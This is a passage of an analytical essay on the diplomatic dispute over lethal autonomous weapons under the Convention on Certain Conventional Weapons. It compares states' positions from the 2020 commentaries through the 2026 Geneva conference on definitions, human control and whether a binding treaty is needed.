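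Sari (2026) offers a legal argument for the stricter view. He holds that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object that the system selects for engagement, so a commander who has approved only a category, such as "armoured vehicles", has not finished verifying when she launches the munition. The American side could answer that a sufficiently reliable system completes the check for her. The main dispute is whether a system may do this, and the joint commentary's criteria, which set no maximum time or area, do not settle it.

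### Which weapons the rules would cover

The two weapons also show why the definition mattered. Brazil recommended the SIPRI and Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, which is almost the same as the GGE's 2024 working description and covers the active protection system. Brazil then proposed adding a description of an "intelligent" system that recognises patterns in combat and learns to make its own decisions about identifying, tracking and engaging targets. Many existing defensive systems would not fit this description. Brazil called the addition "more comprehensive", but it would make the category much smaller if negotiators treated it as a further condition.

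Other governments divided the subject differently. Minor found that some distinguished automation from autonomy, some described people as in or out of a "loop", and others discussed "AI weapons". The United States wrote about autonomous functions, which it said armed forces had used for decades. If autonomy is a matter of degree, no obvious line separates old weapons from new ones, and rules have to depend on how people use them. A sharp definition would make a ban easier to write, but it would also let a government evade the ban by calling its weapon merely automated. Article 36 therefore wanted the talks to keep a broad scope, covering all weapons that apply force by matching sensor readings to a target profile. In the September session, Switzerland and the Red Cross also favoured a wide or less restrictive approach.

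States also disagreed about the word "lethal". Brazil, Germany, Ireland and Mexico suggested in their September statements that the GGE's work need not be limited to lethal weapons. They had good reason, because a weapon that blinds people or destroys a water plant raises the same questions of control, and the same munition may kill one time and only wound another. The wider argument about definitions has continued. The Dutch chair of the later talks said that the GGE's working characterisation of LAWS had "triggered a fundamental discussion", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

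### Decisions over life and death

Cuba, Panama, Portugal and the NAM objected in writing to machines making decisions over human life and death. This objection differs from the concern about errors because it would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. In September, Chile suggested a prohibition on weapons that "make life or death decisions" as a possible common understanding, and several delegations welcomed Chile's statement.

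An obvious reply to this wording, under principle (i), is that machines are not moral agents. But the objection can be made without saying that a machine decides, because a person still dies without any human having considered whether to kill them. Brazil makes a related point, writing that "human sensibility" should have a role in decisions that result in deaths.

Article 36 would turn the objection into a ban on autonomous systems that target people, arguing that such targeting violates human dignity. This ban would be easier to apply than one on machine decisions, because reviewers can examine a target profile. But it would leave some of the moral problem in place. The loitering munition in the example might escape the ban because it searches for armoured vehicles, even though they usually have crews inside.

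## Did the commentaries call for new law, and what became of that dispute?

Some commentaries called for new law. The NAM asked for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, and Brazil asked for a new CCW protocol. The United States did not mention a new treaty in its commentary, although its delegation argued against one in September. Austria, Chile and Costa Rica also made their clearest calls for a treaty in speeches that month. Six years later, the CCW parties have agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons but have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

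### Were the principles ready to use?

Finland and France thought the Guiding Principles were ready for use at home, and the NAM did not. This disagreement affects the treaty question because a government that regards the principles as finished has less reason to want anything more. France fits that pattern, as it was one of the states that called a treaty "premature" in September, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene*. But a state could also apply the principles now and negotiate a treaty to fill the gaps. Algeria wanted to give the principles a legal foundation, Human Rights Watch reports, and Sri Lanka said they were not sufficient to be "the regulative framework that we seek".

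The NAM has the stronger argument. Principle (c) does not specify how much human involvement is required, so an army that supervises every strike and one that launches its weapons and leaves them could both claim to apply it. When states apply the principle nationally, each government therefore decides for itself how much involvement is enough.

### Is existing law enough?

Bruun, drawing on speeches as well as papers, names Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that considered existing law adequate. These three, along with India and Israel, argued that a treaty would be counterproductive because they expected benefits from the weapons. Russia also considered existing law adequate, and put this most bluntly in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), writing that IHL "does not need to be modernized or adapted".

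The best argument for this position is that IHL regulates what people do with weapons, whatever the technology. The United States pointed out in its commentary that if autonomy makes a weapon incapable of distinguishing soldiers from civilians, any use of it is already unlawful. On this view the GGE should clarify how the existing rules apply. In September, the United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020) added that form should follow function, so it was too early to choose an instrument.

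States disagree about what the existing rules require, above all about whether IHL demands human control, and repeating that IHL applies does not settle this. Defenders of existing law can answer that treaty negotiators would face the same disagreement and end up with either ambiguous wording or a text that the main military powers refuse to join. This objection is serious for a treaty under the CCW, where one state can block a decision, but less so for a treaty negotiated elsewhere, which could at least bind the states that want it. Lewis's Just Security article reports the worry that a treaty negotiated elsewhere would leave the world with two sets of rules.

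This camp also objects to ethical arguments for a ban. Russia wrote in 2021 that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience cannot be the "sole sufficient condition" for banning a weapon. Both phrases come from the Martens Clause, a provision in several treaties under which these standards protect people where no specific rule does. But supporters of a treaty also cite predictability and accountability, and states are free to agree on a rule for moral reasons.

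### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty emphasized different things. Austria called in September for an early start to negotiations on an instrument ensuring meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting a target and applying force to it. Costa Rica said that other options could not substitute for a binding agreement. Cuba proposed rules that became stricter as machines became more autonomous and more lethal. Colombia wanted a binding framework in place before armed forces fielded the weapons.

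Colombia's point about timing is a good one, because governments find it easier to give up a weapon before their armed forces depend on it. A treaty could also set a common minimum standard, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets, whereas under the general rules each government judges its own weapons, usually in private.

A rule on human control would be hard to enforce, because an observer who watches a drone hit a truck cannot tell whether a person or the software chose the truck. A state could break the rule without anyone noticing. Much of IHL has a similar weakness, since outsiders rarely know what a commander knew when ordering an attack. States keep those rules anyway, but the problem is a reason to prefer limits that inspectors can check in a weapon's design.

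How many states wanted a treaty in 2020 depends on how support is counted. The Campaign counted more than 65 CCW parties that had endorsed group statements calling for one, and Human Rights Watch concluded that a majority of the parties agreed on the need. 65 of the 125 parties is 52 per cent. The figure includes states that supported a treaty only through a bloc such as the NAM, so it does not measure how many governments would have pressed hard for negotiations.

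### The states that wanted more work first

Austria, Chile and Costa Rica argued in September that it was time to start negotiating. Bruun lists France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States as disagreeing. She does not list France, Japan or the Netherlands among the states that considered a treaty counterproductive, which suggests that they objected mainly to the timing. Germany's position is less clear, because it had promoted the principles with France but also signed the joint commentary. It was apparently willing to discuss the content of rules before deciding on their legal form.

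These governments had a reasonable case. The GGE had no definition of autonomous weapons, and the Netherlands said the group had made the least progress in agreeing on concepts. A treaty that the main military powers rejected would also leave the most advanced weapons outside the rules. Lewis describes an unnamed middle group that wanted gradual progress and feared that American and Russian resistance would drive the others out of the CCW.

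Treaty supporters replied that a minimal definition would be enough to begin. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch, the Campaign used its opponents' word, "premature", to describe compiling existing law and best practices, and said that a treaty was the only logical outcome. That goes too far, because a compilation could have shown negotiators what the existing rules did not cover. But in a forum that works by consensus, a state that never wants a treaty can support "more work" indefinitely.

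### What China asked for

China falls outside these groups. In 2016 it already supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review*, China doubted that such weapons could distinguish between targets and said they could not make proportionate decisions. It added that national legal reviews vary and that their findings are not binding.

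China submitted a commentary in 2020, but Human Rights Watch's report that China called for a binding instrument refers to a speech on 21 September. The Campaign describes the speech more cautiously, as a suggestion to emulate the blinding-laser protocol. Either way, China had already held the position for four years, so it did not come out of the exercise on the Guiding Principles.

China and the NAM both wanted a binding instrument, but China's might have left most autonomous weapons untouched. The laser protocol bans weapons designed to blind people permanently and leaves other military lasers alone. China (2022) proposed something similar for autonomous weapons, which would ban "unacceptable" systems and permit "acceptable" ones that stay under human control. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable system: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task,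 nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing that a competent army would want. For example, it would not cover a loitering munition with a working off switch, however large the area it searched.

### Can autonomy protect civilians?

Opponents of a treaty relied heavily on principle (h), on using the technology to uphold the law. The United States went further in its commentary. It observed that civilians die even when every party obeys IHL, and that the technology could reduce those deaths too. It wanted governments to consider such benefits in legal reviews and in military planning, and asked the GGE to start a catalogue with five uses:

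1. munitions that destroy or disable themselves;
2. better awareness of civilians and civilian objects on the battlefield;
3. better estimates of an operation's likely effects;
4. automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets, for speed and accuracy;
5. less need to fire immediately in self-defence, for example because a vehicle under attack has no crew to protect.

Only the fourth use on the list clearly requires a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. A shell can destroy itself without choosing what to hit, and a commander can still make the decision when software warns her about a nearby school. The list is therefore a good argument for military automation in general but a weaker one against a treaty on autonomous weapons, because such a treaty could still allow most of these uses.

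In its commentary, Russia defended the weapons themselves, arguing that they remove the risks of an operator's tiredness or moral attitudes. It is a real advantage that machines do not get tired or frightened. But a moral attitude can also stop a soldier from firing on civilians, so removing it is not obviously a gain. And while a tired operator may misjudge one vehicle, a fault in a recognition program can cause the same misjudgement in every weapon that runs it.

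The benefits depend on weapons behaving in combat as they did in tests. Bruun reports that Switzerland and the NAM raised this concern, arguing that autonomy makes it harder for users to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States answers with extensive testing and preset limits on each system. This is convincing for a system that shoots down rockets, which look and move much alike, but less so for a weapon that hunts vehicles in a town, where an enemy can disguise its own vehicles or copy civilian ones. The benefits are also hard to verify, because most of the governments that claimed them were developing the weapons and controlled the evidence. Bruun notes that Australia, France, Israel, Japan and the United States were all working on autonomous weapons when they made the argument.

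Pakistan said that states would be more willing to go to war if they no longer risked their own soldiers. If so, more accurate weapons that harm fewer civilians in each attack could still harm more civilians overall. Sri Lanka's main question was whether a machine should ever decide whether a person lives or dies, "irrespective of how precise the target may be".

### The September meeting and Russia's objection

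The Campaign lists 56 states as attending the September meeting, compared with an average of 90 at earlier meetings. Turnout was probably low in part because registration opened only days before. Human Rights Watch describes all 56 as parties to the CCW, but Egypt had only signed it.

Russia had raised procedural concerns and suggested postponing the meeting until 2021. It then stayed away, although the other three states that had objected to remote meetings took part. Lewis could find no public explanation for Russia's absence. Chile's delegate said that "the bear that's not in the room needs to be in the room". Russia later objected to the hybrid format and insisted in an April 2021 paper that the meeting had "no official status". The dispute contributed to the postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November 2020. Bruun suspects that Russia may have used the pandemic to delay the process.

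UNODA dates Gjorgjinski's summary to 19 April 2021, almost seven months after the session. It contains his own observations, and the states did not adopt it as an agreed text.

### From four options to a decision in 2026

The GGE failed to agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. A later chair's summary, covering the work of both years, set out four options, which Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* paraphrases:

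- a binding instrument with prohibitions, regulations, positive obligations or a combination of these;
- a political declaration, possibly based on the Guiding Principles;
- a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practices;
- no further legal measures.

All of these ideas had supporters in September 2020. The principles remained a possible basis for an outcome, but their place in the second option does not show that the commentaries influenced anyone.

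Russia's later papers largely agreed with several pro-treaty governments on practical measures, but not on making them obligatory. In 2021 Russia opposed both a treaty and a moratorium, but accepted that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area could make it more predictable and promote compliance with IHL. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General listed such limits again, along with timely deactivation and continuous monitoring by an operator. However, Russia would let each state choose its own forms of control, and it rejected "meaningful human control" as a concept with no general relation to law.

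Russia also defined LAWS in 2024 as fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. This definition might exclude loitering munitions, which are a kind of ordnance. It is also hard to reconcile with continuous monitoring by an operator.

By 2024 the GGE had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its Dutch chair prepared a draft known as the rolling text, which appears in *Chair's summary* (in den Bosch, 2024). The draft would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest. States would have to limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of operations, and the number of engagements. This two-tier approach received broad support, but delegations still disagreed about whether to put "human" before "control", whether to ban weapons that target people, and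 whether they needed new law at all.

Many of these limits also appear in the 2020 commentaries, but that does not prove In den Bosch took them from there. He attributes his text to states' proposals and positions, the discussions earlier in 2024 and the answers to his own questions. His summary cites Guiding Principle (a) as earlier agreed language that delegations could reuse, but it does not credit the commentaries.

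The CCW parties returned to the question at a week-long conference in Geneva ending on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Its rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia again objected on procedure.

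The three opponents have not changed their position on a treaty since 2020. In 2024, Israel was still asking for further discussion and consensus within the CCW. Austria and Brazil have wanted negotiations all along. Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand have probably changed their position. They signed the joint commentary in 2020, but neither Bruun nor Human Rights Watch names them among the states then calling for a treaty. Six of the seven states that proposed negotiations in 2026 had signed that commentary, and the seventh, Panama, had written its own. The overlap shows that the same governments stayed active, though they may have worked together for reasons unrelated to the commentary. The other three signatories, Chile, Germany and Luxembourg, did not join the proposal, but they may have been among the about 100 countries that supported binding rules.
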